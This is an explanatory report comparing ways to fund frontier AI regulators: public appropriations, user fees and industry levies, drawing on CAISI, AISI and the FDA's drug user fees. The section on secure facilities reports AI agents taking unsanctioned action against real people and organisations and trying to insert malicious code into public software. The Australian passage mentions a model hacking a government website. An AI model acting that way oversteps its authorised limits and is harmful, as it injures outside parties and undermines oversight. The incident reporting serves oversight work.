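# Funding models for AI regulators: appropriations, user fees and industry levies

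## What the money pays for and the three ways to raise it

A regulator needs money for staff, offices and equipment. That money can come from general taxation, charges for individual decisions, or a compulsory contribution from the industry as a whole. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed regulators of sectors such as energy, water and transport. Of the 57 that answered, half relied entirely on charges to industry, 28% entirely on the national budget, and 22% on a mixture, according to the OECD's *Financial resources*.

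Governments now face the same choice for the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI. New York State has legislated for a levy on large developers, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test such systems with government money. CAISI's appropriation for 2026 is about $10 million. AISI and CAISI are closer to laboratories than to regulators that can impose penalties, but their work is the best available evidence of what a frontier AI regulator would spend its money on.

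### What overseeing frontier AI involves

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulation needs a process for setting safety standards, reporting rules that let officials see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. This work requires several kinds of staff. Testers give a model hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. Reviewers read the developer's "safety case", which AISI describes as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting, and look for any step that fails. Investigators work out what happened when a system causes harm or nearly does. Other staff write the standards that developers and outside testers will follow.

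Most of the money pays for staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what CAISI would need to do the tasks the government had given it. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for a typical technical employee, or roughly $350,000 with overheads, and said senior researchers would need more than the normal federal pay cap because AI companies compete for them. It budgeted outside contractors at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, and computing at 8%.

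The computing share may grow. Testers measure a model's work in tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes, and a test that cuts a model off early makes it look weaker than it is. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a leading model completes 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. A single run at the larger allowance still costs only around $10 on average by AISI's figures, but a reliable estimate takes many runs on many tasks. One public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Better methods can offset some of this cost. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test once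 the result is precise enough, which saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in trials.

Secure facilities are the other large need, as an accident in July 2026 showed. AISI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) that had access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and one tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Staff shut the tests down within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the records of every run. The institute also began building tighter network controls and live monitoring. A regulator that tests dangerous abilities has to pay for this kind of security and oversight before it learns anything about the model.

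### Appropriations, user fees and levies

An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum of public money for a stated purpose and period. For example, a town council makes an appropriation when it votes next year's money for the fire brigade. Residents fund the brigade through their taxes, and the amount they pay does not depend on whether they have a fire. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and may name a sum for it, but does not release any money.

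A user fee is a charge for a particular service or decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the example of a national park entrance charge in *Federal User Fees* (2015). The equivalent for a regulator is the charge for examining a licence application, which only applicants pay.

A levy, which some laws call an assessment, is a compulsory periodic charge on firms of a given class, whether or not they ask for anything. Similarly, a ground-floor owner in a block of flats pays a service charge that helps fund the lift. The Australian Department of Finance's *What is the Australian Government Charging Policy?* gives compliance audits across an industry as the typical regulatory example. No firm requests these audits, so the government divides their cost among the group, using a measure that roughly reflects how much work each firm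 causes.

In Australian law, a levy is a tax, and parliament must impose it through a taxation act. Two features distinguish it from general taxation. The Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Government Cost Recovery Policy* says that the government earmarks the proceeds for the activity it provides to the payers, and that revenue should roughly equal the cost of that activity. The US House of Representatives makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* says that the House may treat a so-called fee as tax revenue if the charge could bring in more than the service costs or if the link between payer and beneficiary is weak.

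GAO groups user fees and levies together as "regulatory user fees", and the OECD calls both "fees". Only 19% of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD's survey charged for specific activities such as processing a licence, while most collected a periodic charge based on firms' revenue or activity, which is a levy. The distinction between user fees and levies matters for AI because a developer can avoid a user fee by not applying for anything, and it has little reason to apply where the law doesn't require approval before release.

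### Who ought to pay

The economic argument for taxpayer funding is that safety benefits everybody. If a regulator catches a model that would have helped someone attack a power grid, people who have never used AI are safer, and there is no practical way to charge them for it. The Australian policy lists general policy development, law enforcement, defence and national security as usually unsuitable for charging. Much of frontier AI testing concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, so some of it would fall into these categories even if a government wanted industry to pay.

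The second argument is that an applicant receives a service. GAO's example is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that certifies vehicle engines. The manufacturer gets the certificate it needs to sell the engine, and the public gets cleaner air. The manufacturer's benefit is specific and valuable, so it seems fair to charge for it. The argument is strongest where a product needs approval before it can be sold, and much weaker where testing is voluntary and the developer receives a report it might not have wanted.

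The third argument is that a developer whose product creates risks that make oversight necessary should pay for that oversight. Anderljung and colleagues justify guardrails on AI by its possible "negative externalities", which are harms to people outside the transaction. The Australian policy leads to a similar conclusion without mentioning harm. Under that policy, identifiable groups that create the demand for a government activity should normally pay for it.

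This is probably the best of the three arguments for charging frontier developers, but it is weaker than it seems. A levy that covers a regulator's costs pays for inspectors and computers, not for the damage a bad model might do, so it gives a developer little extra reason to be careful unless the bill rises with the risk. A bill based on revenue rises with the developer's size instead. Firms may also pass the charge on to their customers, which officials from several fee-charging agencies told GAO often happens.

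None of the arguments settles who should control the money. For example, a government could collect a levy from developers, put the proceeds in the treasury, and have the legislature set the regulator's budget each year.

### Who pays, who decides the amount, who permits the spending

An agency needs one legal authority to charge and another to use what it collects, according to GAO. Debates about funding tend to treat the two as one question. The four arrangements below are as GAO described them in 2015.

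| Regulator | Who pays | Who decides the amount | Who permits the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (transaction fees) | Stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation | Congress, through the agency's yearly budget | Congress |
| Environmental Protection Agency (engine certification) | Vehicle and engine makers | The agency, by regulation | Congress |
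| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licence holders and applicants | Congress sets the share of the budget to recover, about 90%; the agency divides it among payers | Congress |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks and federal savings associations | The agency | The agency |

The first two rows show what can happen when an agency can charge fees but needs separate authority to spend them. At the end of the 2014 fiscal year, the Securities and Exchange Commission had $6.6 billion in its account that it could not spend. In earlier years the law had set its fees without reference to its budget, so it collected more than Congress allowed it to use. Congress later tied the fee rates to the agency's appropriation. Engine makers paid their EPA certification fees into a special fund, but Congress never released money from it for the certification programme and gave the agency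 ordinary appropriations instead. By the end of fiscal 2014 the fund, which also held some other fees, had an unspendable balance of $370 million. The industry was nominally paying for its own oversight, but the agency still depended on Congress's yearly vote.

At the other extreme, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own charges, collects them twice a year and spends them without an appropriation. A proposal to make AI developers pay could mean either arrangement or something in between, with very different consequences for the regulator. The OECD concludes that how budgets are decided matters at least as much as where the money comes from.

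### Four tests

GAO usually judges a fee by its efficiency, its fairness, whether it raises enough money, and how hard it is to administer. Those criteria work for a national park fee, but they leave out the main worry about funding a regulator, which is what the payer gets in return. Four other tests suit regulators better.

*Stability* means predictable funding from year to year. Specialists will not leave a well-paid job for a post that may be cut in the next budget. No funding source guarantees stability. Regulators funded by the national budget told the OECD they feared governments would move their money elsewhere, while those funded by charges feared a downturn in the industry.

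*Scale* is whether the money is enough for the job and grows with it. This is hard to achieve in AI. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week, so a testing budget that only kept up with inflation would cover a shrinking share of what models can do.

*Independence* is whether a regulator can reach an unwelcome conclusion, and publish it, without putting its funding at risk.

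*Payer leverage*, a narrower term, means the influence a firm gains over a regulator because the regulator depends on its money. It may first affect which models the staff examine, when they examine them, and for how long. GAO observes that firms sometimes pay fees to get faster and more predictable decisions. A firm can gain a good deal from this even if the regulator's verdict stays the same.

### Independence from whom

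Industry is only one source of pressure. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) lists governments, politicians and consumer groups among those with strong reasons to influence a regulator. Politicians can do so through the yearly budget. Nine in ten regulators in the OECD's 2021 survey had their budgets decided annually. The OECD considers annual appropriations easier to use for pressure than multi-year ones because they respond more to current politics.

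Charges on industry reduce legislators' control over the regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* reports concerns that such charges bypass regular scrutiny and weaken Congress's power of the purse. The public also holds a regulator to account through elected politicians, so an agency that never has to ask them for money can more easily neglect its job as well as resist improper pressure. Under appropriations, a company can't directly threaten the regulator's income, but it can still lobby the legislators who vote on it.

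The danger from industry is generally called regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. Money is one of several routes to capture. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews economists' models of others: "revolving doors", where people move between jobs at the regulator and in the industry; lobbying with selected information; and outright pressure. Over half of the regulators in an earlier OECD survey had no rules against revolving doors, placing no restrictions on where their professional staff had worked before or could work afterwards.

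In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means steering which problems get discussed. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named information management. Regulators' budgets were not among the channels named most often. This is only weak evidence that budgets are harmless, because there were hardly any AI regulators for companies to fund in 2024. But it does suggest that changing the funding model would leave the main channels of influence open.

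Researchers disagree about how often capture happens. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, writing for the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, think that past claims were often "greatly exaggerated" and point to existing defences such as the courts, the press and the requirement that agencies take public comments on their proposals. AI may strain those defences. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology moves fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Of these problems, the knowledge gap is the hardest to fix with money. AISI could run its July tests with the developers' misuse filters off because it was a trusted testing partner. The British government funds the institute, but such access still depends on the companies' cooperation.

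## Paying from the general budget

Congress funds most US federal agencies one year at a time. CAISI's budget is small enough to trace through each step of that process, and many people other than AI developers can raise, cut, redirect or delay it.

### The request

The US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Work on a budget starts long before the fiscal year does. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, sends a budget request to its parent, the Commerce Department. The department adjusts the request to fit its own priorities, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget adjusts it again to fit the President's. The President then sends Congress a single budget for the whole government.

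According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, the agency's next task in June 2026 was to take its 2028 request through these same steps, while Congress was still considering the 2027 request. Money planned that summer will pay for work as late as September 2028, which is a long way ahead for a body that tests AI models.

The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, made up of an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The June slides put the total at $28.0 million. The difference probably comes from how the two documents treat inflation. The slides measure the increase from the 2026 budget, while the submission first adds about $0.9 million to the AI programme for rising costs.

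The increase would create 34 posts, including evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected hiring to take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people over the first year. It assumed salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for the technical posts, well below the $195,200 that IFP assumed for a typical technical employee. Pay and benefits would come to about $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, other outside services, equipment and communications. NIST expected to publish eight reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

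This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut the agency's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with reductions of 32% in quantum science and 35% in biotechnology. Those cuts could still hurt CAISI, because it tests models for biological and chemical threats and NIST's biotechnology laboratories are an obvious source of help.

### The committees

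Each chamber of Congress has an appropriations committee that writes its spending bills. NIST's money is in the bill for commerce, justice and science. The House Appropriations Committee sent its 2027 version, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House on May 15, 2026. The bill would give NIST's research account $1.0 billion, including $274.6 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. That would leave $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration requested.

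NIST's part of the House bill contains no separate sum for CAISI. Committees often leave small programmes out of a bill's text and deal with them in an accompanying report or statement. In fiscal 2026, negotiators from both chambers used such a statement to set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have spent much less on CAISI and still followed the instruction.

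Other committees write authorisations, which decide what agencies exist and what they do. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in a separate draft called the Great American AI Act. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

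An authorisation would not provide any money, but it could make CAISI more secure, because a future commerce secretary could not close a center that the law required. However, a low authorised amount could limit CAISI's funding, because House rules let members object to spending above it, although the House often waives those rules. As written, the bill would authorise $20 million, less than the $27 million the administration has already requested.

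### Enactment, and three years at $10 million

The two chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it. The final law can differ greatly from the administration's request. For fiscal 2026, the administration wanted to cut the whole commerce, justice and science bill by 17.9% (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). In July 2025, the Senate committee instead approved $1.6 billion for NIST, an increase of $447 million (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill to support NIST cyber, AI*). The final law gave NIST $1.847 billion, though more than a third of that was for members' local projects.

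CAISI's own funding has hardly changed. The law firm Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes a January 2024 letter in which four senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked appropriators for $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Congress allowed up to $10 million that March. It extended that spending law for all of fiscal 2025 instead of passing a new one for these agencies, and again allowed up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

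| Date | Step | Sum for CAISI or its predecessor | Did it release money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Four senators' letter | $10 million | No |
| March 2024 | Spending law for fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Yes |
| January 2026 | Spending law for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Yes |
| April 2026 | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | No |
| May 2026 | House committee's spending bill for fiscal 2027 | No separate sum in the text | No |
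| June 2026 | House Science Committee's authorisation bill | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | No |

By a rough calculation using IFP's assumptions about staff, contractor and computing costs, $10 million pays for about 24 people and $27 million for about 65.

### The spending plan

After the President signs a spending law, the executive branch still has to decide how to carry it out. The 2026 law gave agencies 45 days to send Congress a spending plan. The timeline in Gates and Szakal's slides has the executive branch review NIST's plan, so officials outside the agency have another chance to influence it.

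Agencies also do not always spend a year's money within that year. In fiscal 2025 NIST's AI programme, which includes CAISI, received $51.0 million but committed only $38.2 million to salaries, contracts and other costs. It had 81 posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. NIST's research money does not expire at the end of the year, and the agency planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. A larger appropriation does not lead to more testing until the agency has hired people and signed contracts.

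### When Congress is late

If a fiscal year starts without a spending law, agencies that depend on one must stop most of their work, except what protects life or property. To avoid this, Congress often passes a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, which usually lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate but not start anything new.

Congress passed neither a full-year appropriation for NIST nor a stopgap bill in time for October 1, 2025. The resulting funding lapse lasted 43 days, until November 12, and was the longest on record. NIST suspended most of its activities and stopped updating most of its website. A few programmes continued, including the national vulnerability database, which the government exempted, and a laboratory accreditation scheme funded from outside the yearly budget.

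The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was better protected from the lapse because drug and device companies pay for part of its work through user fees. It could use leftover fees from earlier years to keep reviewing applications it had already received. The health department planned to keep about 86% of the agency's staff at work, some because fees paid for them and others because their work protected lives. But the FDA may collect a new year's fees only after Congress has passed an appropriation for that year. Until then, it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

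The effect of a funding lapse on AI oversight would depend on whether the law requires approval before release. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a closed office delays the drug. CAISI's tests are voluntary, so if the center is closed, a developer can release its model without the test and may lose nothing by doing so.

The law that ended the lapse funded the FDA for the rest of the fiscal year but gave NIST only another stopgap. The President signed NIST's full-year funding into law on January 23, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026), when nearly a third of the fiscal year had passed.

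Congress is late again with appropriations for fiscal 2027, although this time, before the year began, it passed a stopgap that expires on December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the bill only on November 12, and labelled it a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators want to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research, by 20%, while Senate appropriators propose a modest increase. A week after the draft appeared, both the amounts and the conditions were still unsettled, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against science cuts.

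CAISI has therefore begun the year without the increase the administration requested in the spring. Even if Congress grants all of it in December, the center will have lost more than two months of hiring. It will then have to fill 34 posts while competing with AI companies that pay far more.

### Longer settlements abroad

Some other governments plan spending several years ahead. Britain's 2025 Spending Review set limits on departments' day-to-day spending up to the 2028–29 financial year. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, said in 2025 that its funding was £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's $11 million base at that year's exchange rates. Parliament still approves spending each year, but the government normally controls a majority there, so British agencies don't face the funding lapses that American agencies do. The settlement doesn't guarantee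 the Institute's funding, however, because it limits only the department's total and ministers can usually move money between programmes.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its money comes from the EU budget, which follows a seven-year plan, currently for 2021 to 2027. Governments agreed on this plan before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the Commission had to fund the new office largely by moving money out of existing programmes. A long plan protects bodies already included in it, but a new regulator in a fast-moving field may have to wait years for a place in the next one.

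Canada's November 2026 budget set aside C$176.3 million over five years for a planned Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to Cole (2026), in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*. That averages about C$35 million a year, which would have to cover oversight of social media and private-sector privacy as well as AI chatbots. The commission could order audits and impose fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament has yet to pass the privacy bill that would give the commission some of its duties, and the government has said that setting it up could take 18 months. A five-year budget commitment shows potential recruits that the government is serious, but Parliament votes most of the money a year at a time, and a later government can change the plan.

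Australia is at an earlier stage. On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", after an OpenAI model hacked a government website. Companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) does not give the regulator's budget or source of funds. A charge on developers would fit the country's general cost recovery policy.

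Multi-year settlements improve stability, because a manager who knows roughly what next year's budget will be can offer permanent jobs and sign longer contracts for computing. The settlements are less help in keeping the budget large enough for the work, since a sum fixed in 2025 reflects what officials expected AI testing to cost at the time.

### Independence from the firms, but not from politicians

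A developer that dislikes a CAISI report can refuse to cooperate with the next test, but the center's staff will still get their salaries.

The executive has more influence because it writes the budget request, and its 2027 request for CAISI describes in some detail what the center should do. About $11 million of the increase is for rapid tests of the abilities and weaknesses of American and foreign models, and of the threats they pose to national security. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". One stated purpose of the whole increase is the global adoption of American AI. Staff whose budget depends on promoting American AI have a reason to hesitate before publishing something damaging about an American company, though this doesn't prove that anyone has altered a result.

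A change of government can also redirect a publicly funded body without changing its budget. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and had it focus more on security and competitiveness, without a vote in Congress. Obernolte's bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and ministers said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could redirect the British institute just as easily, even though it had far more money and a steadier budget than the US one.

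The executive can also hold back money that Congress has approved. Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their appropriations. The Senate's draft bills for 2027 respond in part by requiring more reports on how agencies plan to spend.

Congress also applies pressure through conditions on the money. Some are routine. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, agencies would have to notify the committee immediately when a programme runs more than 10% over its expected cost. This could be awkward for a testing body, because it is hard to predict how much computing a reliable result will need. Other conditions concern policy. In the report on its 2027 bill, the House committee directed NSF to pause new rules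 on public access to the research it funds, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, a social science association. A committee could tell CAISI to pause a type of test in the same way. The instruction would be a sentence in a long report, and most members would never vote on it separately.

Companies can lobby the same committees, and a budget of $10 million is too small to attract much attention from voters or journalists. In the best-known example so far, however, companies asked for more oversight capacity. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies, universities and other organisations that urged Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. They might treat a regulator with real power differently, because the institute's tests were voluntary and it could neither fine a company nor block a release.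 It posed little risk to companies, which stood to gain a lot from a government body that understood their technology.

Even so, lobbying a committee gives a company less influence than paying the regulator directly. The company has to persuade politicians who also hear from its rivals, campaigners and the security agencies, and it can't be sure of the result. If a few large firms paid for the regulator, each would know exactly how much of the budget depended on its payments.

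Defenders of appropriations reasonably reply that what critics call political pressure is democratic control. CAISI spends taxpayers' money on questions of national security, and voters can remove the people who decide its budget and what it should study.

The 2026 budget partly supports this reply. The administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The final bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. It also required agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and barred them from taking money from listed programmes without the appropriations committees' approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. These are also political conditions on spending, but they protected the agencies' staff and programmes from the executive. An agency that answers to both Congress and the president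 has some room to act when they disagree, but it loses that protection when the same party controls both branches and votes together.

The democratic argument is strongest for decisions about the size of the budget and the general purpose of the work, and much weaker for individual findings. An election result has no bearing on whether CAISI has correctly measured how well a model can break into computer networks. Congress could keep control of the budget and still protect the findings, for example by requiring CAISI to publish its results on a fixed schedule and withhold only details that would help an attacker. Officials could still cut the next year's budget after an unwelcome report, but they would have to do it in public, after the report was published.

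## Charging a fee for each review: how drug user fees work and how they would fit AI

A regulator that charges firms for its reviews depends less on a yearly vote of public money. The best-known example is the FDA's programme for prescription drugs, one of several through which the agency charges the industries it regulates. Two proposals for regulating frontier AI cite the FDA's fees as a model. The name "user fee" is a little misleading, because most of the money comes from a yearly charge on drugs the FDA has already approved. The agency still needs Congress's permission to collect and spend the money.

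### From a backlog to $1.4 billion a year

An American company can't sell a new drug until FDA staff have reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. By the early 1990s the agency had a backlog of overdue applications and too few reviewers to clear it. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients went without the drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay fees, and in return the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines, according to the slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Average approval times have fallen since then.

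In 1993, fees paid for 7% of the cost of reviewing drugs. In fiscal 2025 they paid for 77%, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists the current rates.

| Charge | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
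| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Yearly programme fee for each approved product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

A company pays the application fee when it submits the application. It gets 75% back if the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, but nothing if the FDA reviews the drug and rejects it, so the agency earns the same whether it approves or rejects the drug. Many applicants pay nothing, because the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. In fiscal 2025, companies paid the fee for the equivalent of 68 full applications and paid nothing for about 51.

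### How a revenue target becomes a fee

The FDA sets a total for the year and divides it among the payers, a method known as apportionment, rather than charging each payer what its review costs. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows each step. The law set a base of $1,434.4 million. The FDA added $72.2 million for inflation, $4.0 million for recruiting and keeping specialists, $4.9 million for new posts, and $40.6 million for other costs that the law lists. It can also add money when it forecasts more work, but decided it didn't need to that year. The target came to $1,556.0 million.

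By law, application fees must supply 20% of the target, or $311.2 million. Dividing that by the average of 66.469 full-fee applications a year over the previous ten years gives a fee of about $4.68 million. The other 80% comes from the yearly programme fee, and raising it takes about 2,800 payments at the 2026 rate. A company owes this fee for each approved product, counting different strengths separately, up to five for each application. It owes the fee whether or not it asks the FDA for anything that year, so the programme fee is really a levy.

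Congress chose this split because applications are an unreliable source of income. The FDA received about 82 full-fee applications in 2015 and only 45 in 2022. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than the FDA had expected, but programme fees brought in 6% more, and total income was almost exactly on target. If the whole programme had relied on application fees, the same 25% shortfall would have cost it about $350 million.

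Applications used to supply a larger share of the money. Until 2017, they brought in a third, and yearly charges on factories and on products brought in a third each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Congress also added yearly charges to the FDA's medical-device programme in 2007 and moved its generic-drug programme towards them in 2017, both to make income steadier.

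A reserve absorbs smaller shocks. The law requires the FDA to keep enough unspent fee money to run the programme for 10 to 14 weeks. The agency raises the next year's fees if it expects to fall below the minimum and lowers them if it expects to exceed the maximum. For fiscal 2025 it forecast a reserve of 9.8 weeks, so it added $5.0 million to the target.

The FDA pools the fees it collects, so no company pays for its own reviewer, and the agency states that its charges "are not a fee for service". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, suggests otherwise in its discussion of what AI policy can learn from the FDA. It describes a reviewer paid through a particular applicant's fees, with the FDA reporting back to that applicant on how it used the money. The institute's broader worry is that the agency becomes answerable to the companies it reviews. That worry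 doesn't depend on how individual reviewers are paid, because companies as a group supply most of the budget.

### The floor under public funding

When an industry starts paying for its regulator, legislators may be tempted to cut the regulator's public funding by the same amount. Congress tried to prevent this by attaching three conditions to the fees.

The first condition is that the FDA's overall appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, must be at least as large as in 1997 after adjusting for inflation. Otherwise the agency must refund the fees. This is easy to meet, since the 2025 appropriation was $3.52 billion and the minimum was $1.59 billion.

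The second is that Congress must name the amount of fees in each year's appropriation, which is why the FDA couldn't accept new fee-paying applications during the 2025 funding lapse. The agency still holds $78.9 million in fees collected before 2010 that it can't spend because they exceeded the amounts Congress had named. Congress has since changed the wording so that any excess becomes available automatically.

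The third condition is that the FDA must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. It spent $148.0 million that year, and consumer prices have since risen by a factor of about 1.94, so the minimum for 2025 was $287.6 million. The FDA spent $399.0 million.

This floor has stopped Congress from withdrawing public money from drug review, but it has not kept the public share large. The floor rises with consumer prices, while the work has grown much faster, and fees have paid for most of the growth. In 2025, the floor was about 16% of the cost of drug review. Fee revenue has also grown faster than appropriations across the whole agency, rising by more than 30% between fiscal 2021 and 2026 while appropriations rose by about 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

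A floor can also hurt work that fees do not pay for. In 2025, FDA staff worried that a House spending bill would leave the agency too little public money to meet the third condition comfortably. They told Pink Sheet (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*) that the agency might have to cut other programmes to keep enough public money in reviews. If it missed the minimum, it would lose access to far more fee money than it saved.

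A new AI regulator would have no past budget on which to base a minimum appropriation. If Congress used CAISI's $10 million, almost any appropriation would meet the minimum, and fees could pay for nearly everything. Legislators would have to base the minimum on an estimate of the work, and probably set it as a share of the regulator's costs if they wanted public funding to keep up as those costs rose.

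### Deadlines negotiated with the payers

In return for the fees, the FDA agrees to performance goals. The current agreement contains 42 goals for timely review. For example, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within 12 months of receiving them, and on 90% of priority applications within 8 months. Acting on an application can mean rejecting it, so the goals do not promise approval. The FDA also aims to reply within 30 days when a company responds to an order halting a clinical trial. According to preliminary figures, it met 8 of its 10 main review goals in fiscal 2025.

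The same agreement contains more than 250 other commitments, such as publishing guidance, running pilot schemes and holding workshops. Fee payers therefore influence much more of the agency's work than its reviews of individual applications.

The authority to charge fees lasts five years, and the FDA negotiates a new agreement with industry before each renewal. A section of federal law, U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements*, sets out the procedure:

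1. The FDA asks for public comments and holds a public meeting before negotiations begin.
2. It negotiates with the industry, and publishes minutes within 30 days of each session.
3. During the negotiations it talks to patient and consumer groups at least once a month, in separate discussions.
4. It presents the result to the relevant committees of Congress, publishes it, takes comments for 30 days and holds another public meeting.
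5. It makes any changes it thinks necessary and sends the recommendations to Congress, this time by January 15, 2027.

This is fairly open by the standards of government budgeting, but the industry can bargain over the terms, while patients and consumers can only comment on them. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that industry negotiators in the current round asked in February why the FDA's payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. Consumer groups met separately with the FDA in April, when officials gave them an overview of an agreement that had already been proposed (FDA, 2026).

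According to the FDA's slides, the negotiations cover process and resources, with "no discussion of policy". But these are hard to separate from policy, because a deadline affects how long a reviewer can spend on a worrying result, and a promise to hold more meetings with companies takes staff away from other work.

Congress could change the negotiated agreement, but it has generally accepted the terms as they are, according to the Congressional Research Service. By the time it votes, rejecting the agreement would endanger most of the money for drug review. The last renewal became law on September 30, 2022, the day the old authority expired. The FDA had to draw on its reserve and plead with companies to pay promptly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. A five-year renewal lets a regulator plan further ahead than a yearly appropriation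 does, but it risks a much larger loss of funding when the five years end.

### What the AI proposals borrow

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to get government approval, under a system based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before starting any training run above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would set conditions for the model's release and for safety measures afterwards.

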